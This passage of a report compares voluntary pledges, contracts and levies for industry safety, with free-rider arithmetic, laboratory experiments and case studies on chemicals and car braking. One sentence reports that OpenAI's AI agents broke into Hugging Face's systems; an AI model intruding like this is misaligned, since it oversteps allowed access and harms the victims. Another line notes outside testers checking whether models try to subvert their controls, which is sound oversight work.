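# Voluntary and binding industry safety commitments: which ones are kept, and which ones are paid for

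## What is being compared

Industry safety commitments are undertakings by companies to limit harm from their products, workplaces or research. Some are public promises, which a company can drop when it likes. Others are contracts, treaties or statutes, a few of which also require companies to pay into a common fund. Governments, trade unions and campaigners have tried all of these forms in medicine, consumer goods, shipping and clothing manufacture. They are now pressing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to accept some of these forms.

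Many of these commitments concern a shared safety measure, meaning a safety practice, service or fund that also benefits firms and people who did not pay for it.

Influenza surveillance is an old example. Flu viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers need to know which strains are spreading before they start production. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the laboratories that track them. By WHO's account, the network began with a centre in London and 21 collaborating laboratories, mainly in Europe and North America. It now includes institutions in more than 129 countries, according to *From a Sample to the Influenza Vaccine* (2025) by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Clinics send patients' samples to a national laboratory. WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) counts seven specialist centres that help detect new strains and guide the vaccine's composition.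 Anyone who gets a well-matched flu shot benefits, regardless of who paid for the laboratories.

A factory inspection programme works in much the same way. Suppose twenty clothing brands buy from one factory and only one pays an engineer to check the building's columns and wiring. The workers are safer, and the other nineteen brands run less risk of a disaster at their supplier without spending anything. Brands that bought from Bangladesh faced this situation after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, and many joined collective inspection agreements.

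Independent testing of AI models is the newest of the three. Outside specialists get access to a model, often before its release, and look for dangerous abilities or behaviour its developer did not intend. In November 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. Rival developers can read, without paying, whatever Apollo publishes, and people who have never used an OpenAI product are safer if the testers catch a serious fault.

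### Why firms underpay

A firm that helps fund a shared measure pays its full contribution but gets only part of the resulting benefit. Suppose ten equal-sized firms share a measure that prevents three dollars of losses for every dollar spent, with the savings spread evenly. A firm that contributes one dollar gets 30 cents back, and the other nine firms get $2.70 between them. If every firm contributed a dollar, each would get three dollars back. But a firm that considers only its own finances will contribute nothing, whatever it expects the others to do. Benefiting from a shared measure while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding.

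As a result, a measure usually gets too little money, and less often none at all. If one of the ten firms in the example were much larger than the rest and suffered 40% of the losses, each dollar spent would at first save it $1.20, so it would pay even if no other firm did. It would stop once the next dollar saved it less than a dollar, even though further spending might still be well worthwhile for the industry as a whole.

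A firm's incentive to pay also depends on whether somebody can shut it out if it doesn't. A laboratory can withhold virus samples from a manufacturer, but nobody can withhold cleaner air or the public's confidence in an industry that has had no accidents. Where exclusion is possible, the organiser can use conditional access, in which a firm must pay or comply to get something it needs.

### Legal force, number of parties, money

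People who debate these schemes often compare a voluntary bilateral agreement with a binding multilateral regime that includes payments. The two differ in legal force, number of parties and whether anyone has to pay, so if the binding regimes did better, nobody could tell from that comparison which difference was responsible. This matters to a negotiator who can get only one of the three. For example, a government without the votes for a levy may still be able to turn a pledge into a contract, and it needs to know whether that alone is worth the effort.

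Voluntary pledges and binding regimes differ in legal force. A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company that no court or regulator can enforce as such. In a binding regime, a statute, treaty or enforceable contract sets the duties, and a breach has a consequence. The distinction is not always sharp. Koremenos (2014), writing about international institutions, separates an agreement's legal status from whether it contains particular elements, such as punishment provisions. A treaty can therefore be law and still contain no penalty for breaking it. A pledge, in turn, may owe much of its effect to a regulatory threat, the prospect that a law will follow if the voluntary scheme fails.

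The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* applies the term "voluntary" to commitments that firms make alone, agreements they negotiate with a government and public programmes they may join. The OECD distinguishes these mainly by the degree of public involvement. A company can make its own promise as easy as it likes, but it usually has to accept the agency's terms when it joins a public programme.

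For a shared safety measure, the number that matters is how many firms have to act. In diplomacy, "multilateral" refers to governments, and a treaty among a hundred governments may not bind any company until each government passes a law. A bilateral agreement joins one company and one authority or body, and it may or may not be legally binding. A multi-party contract is a legally enforceable agreement that many companies sign on the same terms. Several bilateral agreements are not equivalent to one, because they don't oblige the authority to hold every company to the same terms. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's contact point for AI testing, has separate agreements with five companies. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that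 CAISI has since renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026.

"Payment" here means money that goes to a shared service or fund. It does not include what a firm spends on its own compliance, such as the cost of installing fire doors in a factory. A payment may be a donation, with the giver choosing the amount, a fee for access, or a levy, which is a compulsory payment by firms, set by a formula and reserved for a stated purpose.

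The designs in use combine these features in many ways.

| Design | Legal force | Firms involved | Payment to a shared service or fund | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-company pledge | None | One | None | OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" |
| Joint pledge | None | Several | None | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026 |
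| Donation scheme | None | Any that choose to give | The giver sets the amount | British gambling operators' donations for research and treatment before 2025 |
| Bilateral agreement | Varies | One | Usually none | CAISI's testing agreement with xAI |
| Multi-party contract | Arbitrators or courts can enforce it | All that sign | Often a membership fee | The 2013 Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh |
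| Conditional access with payment | Varies; the main lever is the thing that firms need | All that use the service | A yearly contribution | The influenza framework, under which manufacturers that use WHO's laboratory network contribute to pandemic preparedness |
| Statute without a levy | Law | All within its scope | None | The US Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, on child-resistant packaging |
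| Statute with a levy | Law | All within its scope | Compulsory, by formula | Great Britain's gambling levy, in force since April 2025 |
| Treaty with payments | Treaty, carried out through national law | All within its scope in the member countries | Compulsory, by formula | The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, to which companies that receive oil by sea contribute |

Money and legal force do not always go together. The influenza framework brings in US$28 million a year in contributions, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, but it is a resolution of WHO's member states, not a treaty. The packaging statute is legally binding but raises no money for a common fund.

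### Four ways to measure a result

Participation is the share of eligible firms, or of their output, that has joined a scheme. The two measures can differ widely. If one company makes half of an industry's goods and fifty small ones make the rest, a scheme that only the large company joins has about 2% of the firms but 50% of the output. Output is usually the better guide to how much danger a scheme covers, but it can mislead when a small firm makes an unusually hazardous product.

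Compliance is the share of what was agreed that participants carry out. Advocates of voluntary schemes like to quote it, and on its own it can mislead badly. Suppose that firms with 30% of an industry's output sign a pledge and carry out 90% of what they promised. Suppose also that a law on the same subject would reach every firm, and that the firms would carry out only 60% of what it required. Assuming that compliance is spread evenly across output, the share of output that each design covers is participation multiplied by compliance:

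Pledge: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or 27% of output

Law: 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60, or 60% of output

The law has much lower compliance than the pledge but covers more than twice as much. At 90% compliance, the pledge would match the law only if firms with two-thirds of the industry's output signed up. The example favours the law a little, since real statutes often exempt small firms and may not reach foreign ones, so participation falls below 100%. It also assumes that the pledge and the law require the same thing. A law with lower compliance may still be worth having if it demands twice as much, but may not be if legislators weakened it to get it passed.

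To judge compliance, we also need a list of what is due and when. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It names no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, so six auditors could judge six companies by six different standards. Some dates came only at a meeting on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, which an outsider can check. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027, so a company could miss that date without clearly breaking its commitment.

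For money, the equivalent measure is the collection rate, which is money received divided by money due. A levy has a formula that sets the amount due, so anyone with the accounts can work out the rate. A donation scheme has no amount due unless its organisers set a target, and they can choose a low one. The rate therefore has to be reported alongside the amount received. A scheme that meets a $1 million target has a collection rate of 100%, but it raises one-eightieth as much as a scheme that receives $80 million against a $100 million target.

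Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the scheme. It is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires estimating what firms would have done otherwise. In the example of the 27% and the 60%, suppose that firms with 20% of output were already taking the precaution before anyone proposed a pledge or a law. Signing a pledge costs these firms the least, so suppose that they all signed. The pledge has then added 7 percentage points and the law 40.

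The same problem arises with real commitments. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors, and OpenAI said their work supported its commitments under the Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators before the Accord existed. He did so after OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and after OpenAI's rival Anthropic had announced a similar programme. It is therefore unclear how much the Accord contributed to OpenAI's use of outside assessors.

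### Why the label settles little

The legal form of an agreement is not a reliable guide to how well firms keep it. There are good reasons to expect some connection, since a penalty makes a breach more expensive. But a binding agreement can go unenforced because the regulator has no inspectors, or because no party wants the expense of suing another. Firms may keep a voluntary agreement because their customers are watching, because they fear legislation, or because it required almost nothing of them. High compliance with an easy promise is the least informative result, and it is common because companies have some say in what they promise.

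So the comparison has to rest on records: inspection reports, accounts of money received, and evidence of what firms were doing before the scheme began. Such records exist for a fair number of older schemes. Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues (2012) reviewed evaluations of voluntary agreements between business and government while helping to plan the assessment of one in England, the Public Health Responsibility Deal. For AI the record is short, and people already dispute what it contains. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but when the details appeared in November, researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators had narrow remits and could not see the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen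 the arrangement.

The first question is which designs get more of the agreed work done and raise more money, counting participation and additionality as well as compliance. Most of the evidence comes from public health, product safety and accident compensation, where schemes have run long enough to produce data. The second question is whether those results carry over to frontier AI developers. A vaccine manufacturer pays towards flu surveillance partly because it needs what the laboratories produce. A design that worked on vaccine manufacturers may get very little from AI developers unless they need something comparable from a common body, or stand to lose something comparable by staying out.

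## Working out whether a firm gains by joining

A firm deciding whether to join a scheme has to compare how it would fare inside and outside it. Suppose each of the ten equal firms in the earlier example can spend $10 million on a safety measure that saves every firm in the industry, itself included, $3 million.

A firm that acts alone pays 10 and gets 3, so it loses 7. If all ten firms act, each pays 10 and gets 30, a gain of 20. If one firm then drops out, it saves 10 and loses only the 3 that its own measure brought it, so its gain rises from 20 to 27. A firm is 7 better off not acting, however many others act.

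| Firms acting | Gain for each firm that acts | Gain for each firm that does not | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | n/a | 200 |

### The group that holds without enforcement

Suppose that no court or regulator enforces the commitment, that firms may join or leave freely, and that members decide together and spend only if they gain as a group. Three members would each pay 10 for a benefit of 9, so they would not spend. Four members would each pay 10 for a benefit of 12, a gain of 2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop spending and the leaver would get nothing, so it stays.

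Without joining, a fifth firm gets 12 from the spending of the other four. If it joined, it would get 15 but pay 10, leaving it with 5. It therefore stays out, and so do the remaining five firms.

The stable group is therefore the smallest one whose members gain anything. Its size is the cost to one firm divided by the benefit that each measure brings it, rounded up. Here 10/3 is 3.33, so the group has four members. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, derive the same ratio. Four members produce a gain of 80 out of a possible 200. If the industry had a hundred such firms, and each measure still saved every one of them 3, the stable group would still have four members and would produce only 4% of the possible gain.

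The example is similar to but simpler than a model in the economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which studies treaties that no outside body can enforce. The model assumes identical countries. Those that sign choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself, taking the others' choices as given. Any country may join or withdraw. An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

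The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of the model with ten countries. Each country's benefit rises in proportion to the total pollution cut, and its cost rises with the square of its own cut. Without an agreement, each country earns 3,800. If three sign, they earn 4,600 each and the outsiders earn 6,200 each. A fourth country would earn only 5,600 by joining, less than the 6,200 it earns outside, so it stays out. The total for all ten rises from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would bring it to 200,000, so the stable treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

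In this version, countries cut some pollution even on their own, and if a member leaves, the rest cut less but do not stop. The size of the stable group depends on such details, and in the FAO account it ranges from no members to all of them under other assumptions about costs and benefits. The account also describes a difficulty that the ten firms share. Every party would rather be outside the group, so it is not obvious who would form it.

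*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that a self-enforcing treaty can hold some 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperating are small. The ten firms would be in the same position if each measure saved every firm 1.05 instead of 3. Nine members would each get back only 9.45 of the 10 they spent, so they would give up, while ten would each get 10.50. All ten would therefore join and none would leave, but each would gain only 0.50. An industry's full voluntary participation may therefore be a sign that there was little to gain.

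### A deal that takes effect only if all join

Under a clause that requires no spending until all ten firms have signed, a firm that refuses gets nothing instead of 27, because there is no scheme for it to benefit from. If it signs, it gets 20. But a firm can still gain 7 by signing and then quietly spending nothing, so something else has to make the signatories perform.

Treaties commonly use a weaker form of the clause, with a minimum below 100%. McEvoy and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which needed 55 parties with at least 55% of 1990 emissions between them, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which needed 11 countries with two-thirds of 1986 consumption. They also cite a stricter case, a convention on the North-East Atlantic that needed all 13 of its parties. A minimum that counts emissions or output as well as signatures is harder to reach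 with small members alone.

With a lower minimum, fewer firms can block the agreement, but some can free-ride. If seven of the ten firms had to sign, each member would gain 11 and each outsider 21. The seven would stay, because any departure would cancel the agreement, but every firm would prefer to be one of the three outsiders.

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested this trade-off in a lab experiment. They cite an earlier analysis showing that almost all environmental treaties set a minimum level of participation, so researchers have few treaties without one for comparison. In the experiment, 196 students in Hamburg played ten rounds in groups of four. Each student had 20 units of money per round, and every unit put into a common pot returned 0.4 units to each of the four students. Before each round, the students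 could join an agreement that required its members to put in all 20 units. Some groups needed all four students to join, some needed three, and some tried for four and fell back to three if that failed.

| Rule | Rounds in which an agreement formed | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three of four are enough | 44% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three if that fails | 53% | 12.4 |

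The easier rule did not produce more agreements, and the differences in how often agreements formed were not statistically significant. Contributions were significantly lower where three members were enough, partly because the fourth student usually put in very little.

McEvoy and colleagues had 72 people play 20 rounds in groups of six. Each contribution cost the contributor 10 and, in the basic version, brought every player in the group 4.5, so members gained only if at least three joined. Players first voted on the minimum number of members for an agreement to form, then decided whether to join, and they could see how many others had joined. Where contributions from all six were useful, groups chose a minimum of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and agreements formed most of the time. In other groups, contributions beyond the third added no benefit, so the best outcome was for three players to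 contribute and three to free-ride. A three-member agreement formed in only 23% of those rounds. Even when these groups had voted for a minimum of three, they failed to form a three-member agreement about half the time.

In the basic version, each member of a three-person agreement gained 3.5 while each outsider gained 13.5. Some players gave up the 3.5, which McEvoy and colleagues attribute to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Only 12 groups took part, so the percentages are rough. The Hamburg students were more tolerant of free riders. Where three members were enough, 35% of rounds produced an agreement with one person outside it. A single free rider may be easier to accept than three. Companies also have a commercial reason to object to free riders, since a rival that has saved 10 can spend it on lower prices.

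The number of firms may matter more than the exact minimum. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, found that small groups set up bodies to punish free riders, and that cooperation improves when they do. But Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, found that such bodies almost never formed once groups grew from four people to eight or twelve. Arithmetic explains part of the difficulty when every firm must join. If each firm has an independent 95% chance of signing, all of them will sign 81% of the time in a group of four, but only 60% of the time in a group of ten.

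*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports an experiment in which agreements that required lower contributions did not attract more members. It helped to let each member propose a minimum contribution and then bind all of them to the lowest proposal. An organiser can also promise refunds if the total falls short, so that no firm loses money by signing early. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) analyses a public goods game with such refunds.

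The clause is weaker if the firms that signed can waive it, which players in these laboratory games could not do because the rules enforced the minimum. Suppose nine firms have signed and the tenth refuses. The nine can let the deal lapse and get nothing, or drop the clause and gain 17 each. The tenth firm can work this out too, so it holds out for its 27. Firms are more likely to believe the clause if somebody else controls it, for example a foundation that will add money only if all ten sign by a certain date.

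### Fines and lost benefits

A fine can deal with the firm that signs and then spends nothing. Call the fine F, and the probability that an inspector catches the firm q. Skipping the measure gains the firm 7 and costs it q × F on average, so a firm that looks only at average costs will comply when

qF > 7

If inspectors catch half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed 14. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 70, which is seven times the cost of the measure and may be more than a small firm can pay. So a large maximum fine in a statute is weak evidence of a strong incentive unless we also know how often inspectors check.

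Firms have an advantage over countries in enforcing agreements. According to the FAO account, firms can sign contracts that a national court will enforce, while no court can force a country to accept a punishment. But many countries outlaw cartel agreements, according to the same account, so competitors need to be sure that a joint safety contract doesn't count as one.

A contract can fine only the firms that signed it. If nine have signed, the tenth still gets 27 if it stays out and 20 if it joins, and a fine for signatories changes neither figure. Barrett's 1998 paper concludes that the obstacle to cooperation between countries is the difficulty of deterring free riders, not of making members comply. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. A statute can enforce both for every firm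 it covers. A contract needs another way to bring firms in, such as the clause that all must join.

The organiser may instead be able to reserve a benefit for members, such as laboratory data or the right to supply a large customer. If the benefit is worth V and taking part otherwise leaves a firm 7 worse off, the firm joins when V exceeds 7. Unlike the clause, this works even on the first firm to consider joining, because the calculation doesn't depend on how many others have joined. If membership just means paying a fee, the organiser also has little to check, since it knows who has paid.

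But the organiser has to be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett's 2008 article warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. A customer that would lose 9 by dropping a supplier may well keep buying from it, and a supplier that expects this will stay out. A health agency may likewise be unwilling to carry out a threat to withhold something patients need.

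### The threat of a law

Many safety measures protect the public but save the firms nothing. In the example, each firm would then gain zero from each measure instead of 3. A firm that spends 10 would lose 10 even if all the others took part, so a clause that all must join is useless. Firms may still adopt such measures to avoid a law.

Suppose that a proposed law would cost each firm 15, more than the voluntary version because it gives firms less freedom in how they meet the standard. Let p be the probability that the law passes if firms do nothing, and assume that voluntary action ends the matter. Waiting costs a firm 15p on average and acting costs it 10, so it acts when

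10 < 15p, or p > 2/3

This is a simple case of the threat model associated with *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998). The earlier *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that suits both, but that its strength depends on the probability of legislation. With the numbers above and a 40% chance of a law, a firm would accept a measure costing up to 6. The regulator could still announce an agreement, but it would require much less.

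Free riding returns when the threat applies to a whole industry. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, work through a case with two identical firms that emit 10 units each. A regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16 and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms don't meet that target themselves. Under the tax, each firm would cut to 8 units and keep a profit of $64. If both volunteered, each would keep $96. If only one volunteered, it would have to cut to 6 units to meet the target and would keep $84, while the other would still emit 10 units and keep $100. So one firm makes the whole cut, because it still keeps more than it would under the tax.

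The regulator still gets its 16 units, but at a higher total cost, because one firm making a deep cut spends more than two firms making shallow ones. Dawson and Segerson show that, with many identical firms, the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members would rather meet it than face the tax. In the ten-firm example, if legislators would drop a law with an 80% chance of passing once eight firms acted, those eight would each pay 10 to avoid an expected cost of 12, and the other two would pay nothing.

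Firms can also lobby to make legislation less likely, and *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) includes this effect in its model. Suppose that spending 2 per firm on lobbying cut the chance of legislation from 80% to 50%. Each firm's total expected cost would be 9.50, made up of 2 for lobbying and 7.50 in expected costs from legislation. The industry would lobby, because 9.50 is less than the 10 each firm would spend on the measure.

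### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Real firms are unequal, which can help when one firm suffers so much of the losses that it pays for measures by itself, like the large firm in the earlier example. A reluctant firm can instead block a deal. Suppose one firm gets only 0.9 from each measure. It would lose 1 if all ten firms acted, so it would veto a deal that needed everyone, although the other nine would gain 20 each. The other nine could win its agreement by paying it a little more than 1. A reluctant firm may gain even more in negotiations with a regulator. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, finds that the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

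Like a benefit withheld from non-members, reputation can give a firm a reason to join. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a single seller that offers poor environmental quality if it deals with consumers only once, but may offer better quality when dealings repeat and it can build a reputation. For one of the ten firms, a reputation worth more than 7 would be enough to make joining worthwhile. But customers would have to be able to tell members from non-members. If they only have a vague sense that the industry is safe, the free rider gets that benefit too.

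Repeated dealings between the firms themselves also make cooperation easier, at least in theory. Suppose they face the same choice every year and one departure would end the scheme for good. A firm that leaves gains 7 once and loses 20 in every later year, so a firm will stay if it values a dollar next year at 26 cents or more today (7/27). But the threat to end the scheme is hard to believe, because the nine remaining firms could still gain 17 each by carrying on. Barrett's 1994 article includes a second model in which countries meet repeatedly and can renegotiate after one of them breaks the agreement. In that model too, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

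The calculation changes when safety depends on the weakest firm, which economists call a weakest-link problem. For example, thieves may need to find only one AI developer with poor security to copy a dangerous kind of model. Suppose acting costs each of the ten firms 10, and each gets 30 if all ten act and nothing otherwise. Once nine have acted, the tenth gains 20 by joining, so it has no reason to free-ride. But a firm that doubts that all the others will act will keep its money. A group of four would achieve nothing in this case, and proof that each firm has done its part may be more useful than a fine.

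### What to ask about an industry

A designer will rarely have exact figures, and often doesn't need them. If leaving is worth somewhere between 5 and 9 to a firm, and the organiser can withhold something worth 50, a better estimate would not change the decision. But the designer does need at least a rough answer to each of these questions:

- How much does the measure cost one firm, and how much of the benefit comes back to that firm? Past accident losses and insurance claims are better evidence than what firms say in negotiations.
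- How many firms have to act before joining pays, and how many are there in the industry? If the answers are four and a hundred, an agreement that relies on goodwill will probably stay small.
- Is there anything that firms need and that somebody can withhold? Would that person still withhold it if doing so cost them money?
- Who would check on compliance, how often, and what is the largest fine that a typical firm could pay?
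- If firms do nothing, how likely is a law, what would it cost them, and could they lower the odds more cheaply by lobbying? Would the threat remain after they signed?
- Which firm gains the most from the measure, and which gains the least? The first may pay for a large share by itself, and the second may need compensation.
- Does one careless firm undo the work of the rest? If so, who will pay to bring that firm up to standard?

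## Judging whether a voluntary pledge changed anything

When a pledge has run for a few years, its organisers can usually point to an improvement. Showing that the pledge caused it is harder, because technology also gets cheaper, laws tighten and old factories close over the same years.

The usual approach is to look for similar firms that did not sign. Suppose members of a pledge cut their emissions from 100 tonnes to 80 over five years, while comparable firms outside it went from 100 to 75. The members can truthfully advertise a 20% cut, yet they did worse than the outsiders. Economists call the comparison a difference-in-differences:

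Effect = change among members − change among non-members = (−20) − (−25) = +5

On these figures, the pledge left members' emissions 5 tonnes higher than they would have been without it. This holds only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and the best way to check is to compare their trends before the pledge began. If members' emissions were already falling by one tonne a year less than outsiders', the 5 tonnes simply continue that trend, and the pledge had no effect.

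Firms also choose whether to sign, which creates selection bias. A company that has already ordered cleaner equipment loses nothing by signing, and the pledge then gets credit for the equipment. A company with a poor record may sign for protection, which makes the pledge look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* points out that nobody can know the direction of this bias in advance.

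An evaluator can reduce the bias by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined. This removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms, but it works only if enough firms join or leave during the period. Another method uses an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes a firm to join but has no direct effect on the result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. The pressure might persuade the whole company to join a programme, but it would not by itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana then become cleaner, membership is a likely cause. The method fails if Dow copies the New Jersey improvements to its other plants.

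None of this helps if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. For example, the number of firms with a written safety policy is easy to collect but may have little to do with how many people get hurt.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In October 1989 the main trade association for US chemical manufacturers created a programme called Responsible Care. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each firm's reputation depended on how carefully the others behaved.

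The association made the programme a condition of membership. Firms had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered firms' practices but not their results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never expelled a firm for failing to meet the requirements.

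The programme is unusually easy to study, because US factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and rated it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

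The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that stayed out. That fits the theory that firms with the most to lose will pay for a shared measure first. Members were also dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, so simply comparing their emissions with those of non-members would have been biased against the programme.

King and Lenox compared rates of improvement instead. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could report progress even though, relative to their sectors, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because that method relies on firms that joined or left after 1990. They are therefore more confident that the programme did not improve members' performance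 than that it made it worse.

The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 because non-members sped up, while members improved no faster than before. A possible explanation, according to King and Lenox, is that Responsible Care drew critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, the programme caused part of the non-members' progress, and comparing the two groups understates what it achieved.

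Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that King and Lenox's comparison of firms with themselves relied on too few firms and on poor production data. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They used instruments of the kind in the Dow example, as well as whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. In their final analysis, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the association. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. In an earlier draft, with fewer plants, they found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, so the evidence that membership raised pollution is weaker than the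 evidence that it failed to reduce it.

The programme has a better record on accidents. Between 1988 and 2001, membership appears to have prevented 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on how the analyst corrects for self-selection. Even the lower figure matters in an industry where a single accident can kill many people. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

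Members also seem to have benefited from joining. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one firm's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm decreased once the programme existed. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that members had fewer planned government safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. These are good reasons for a firm to join, but neither depends on cutting emissions. If inspectors visit members less often because of their membership, the pledge may even weaken the enforcement of existing law.

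### What outside auditors changed

To stop members from assessing themselves, the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, required independent audits of every member from 2005, to be completed by the end of 2007. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that accredited auditing firms examined both headquarters and individual facilities, and that members had to renew their certificates every three years.

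In the finished paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Any improvement from the audits was too small for either team to detect, but these results do not prove that the effect was zero, especially for accidents, which are rare.

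The auditors checked management systems. A firm needed procedures for setting environmental goals and assessing whether it had met them, but the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. An honest auditor could therefore pass a factory that was polluting as much as ever. Adding an audit to a vague promise will probably give organisers better evidence that firms have kept it, but it won't make the promise more specific.

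The association's own figures have a different weakness. Without equivalent figures for non-members, readers can't tell whether Responsible Care had anything to do with changes in members' emissions. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% since 2017, while the number of facilities reporting them had risen by 14%. The 2025 edition reports a 6% reduction in these emissions since 2017. Both editions also report that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits, which is a measure of activity rather than results.

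### Cars: automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. Twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised in March 2016 to make it standard on virtually all new light vehicles. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body whose members are insurance companies.

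Unlike the chemical codes, the pledge had a deadline and a measurable standard. According to IIHS (2016), the deadline for light vehicles was the production year starting on 1 September 2022. In track tests at 12 and 25 mph, the system had to reduce the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both. "Virtually all" came to mean at least 95% of the vehicles a company produced. Each company filed a figure every year, and the two bodies published it.

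The figures for 2019 to 2022 come from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). Automotive Fleet's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light duty vehicles* reported the result for the final year.

| Year to 31 August | Carmakers that had reached 95% so far | General Motors | Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | Jaguar Land Rover |
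|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 29% | 10% | 0% |
| 2020 | 10 | 47% | 14% | 0% |
| 2021 | 12 | 58% | 43% | 60% |
| 2022 | 15 | 73% | 96% | 75% |
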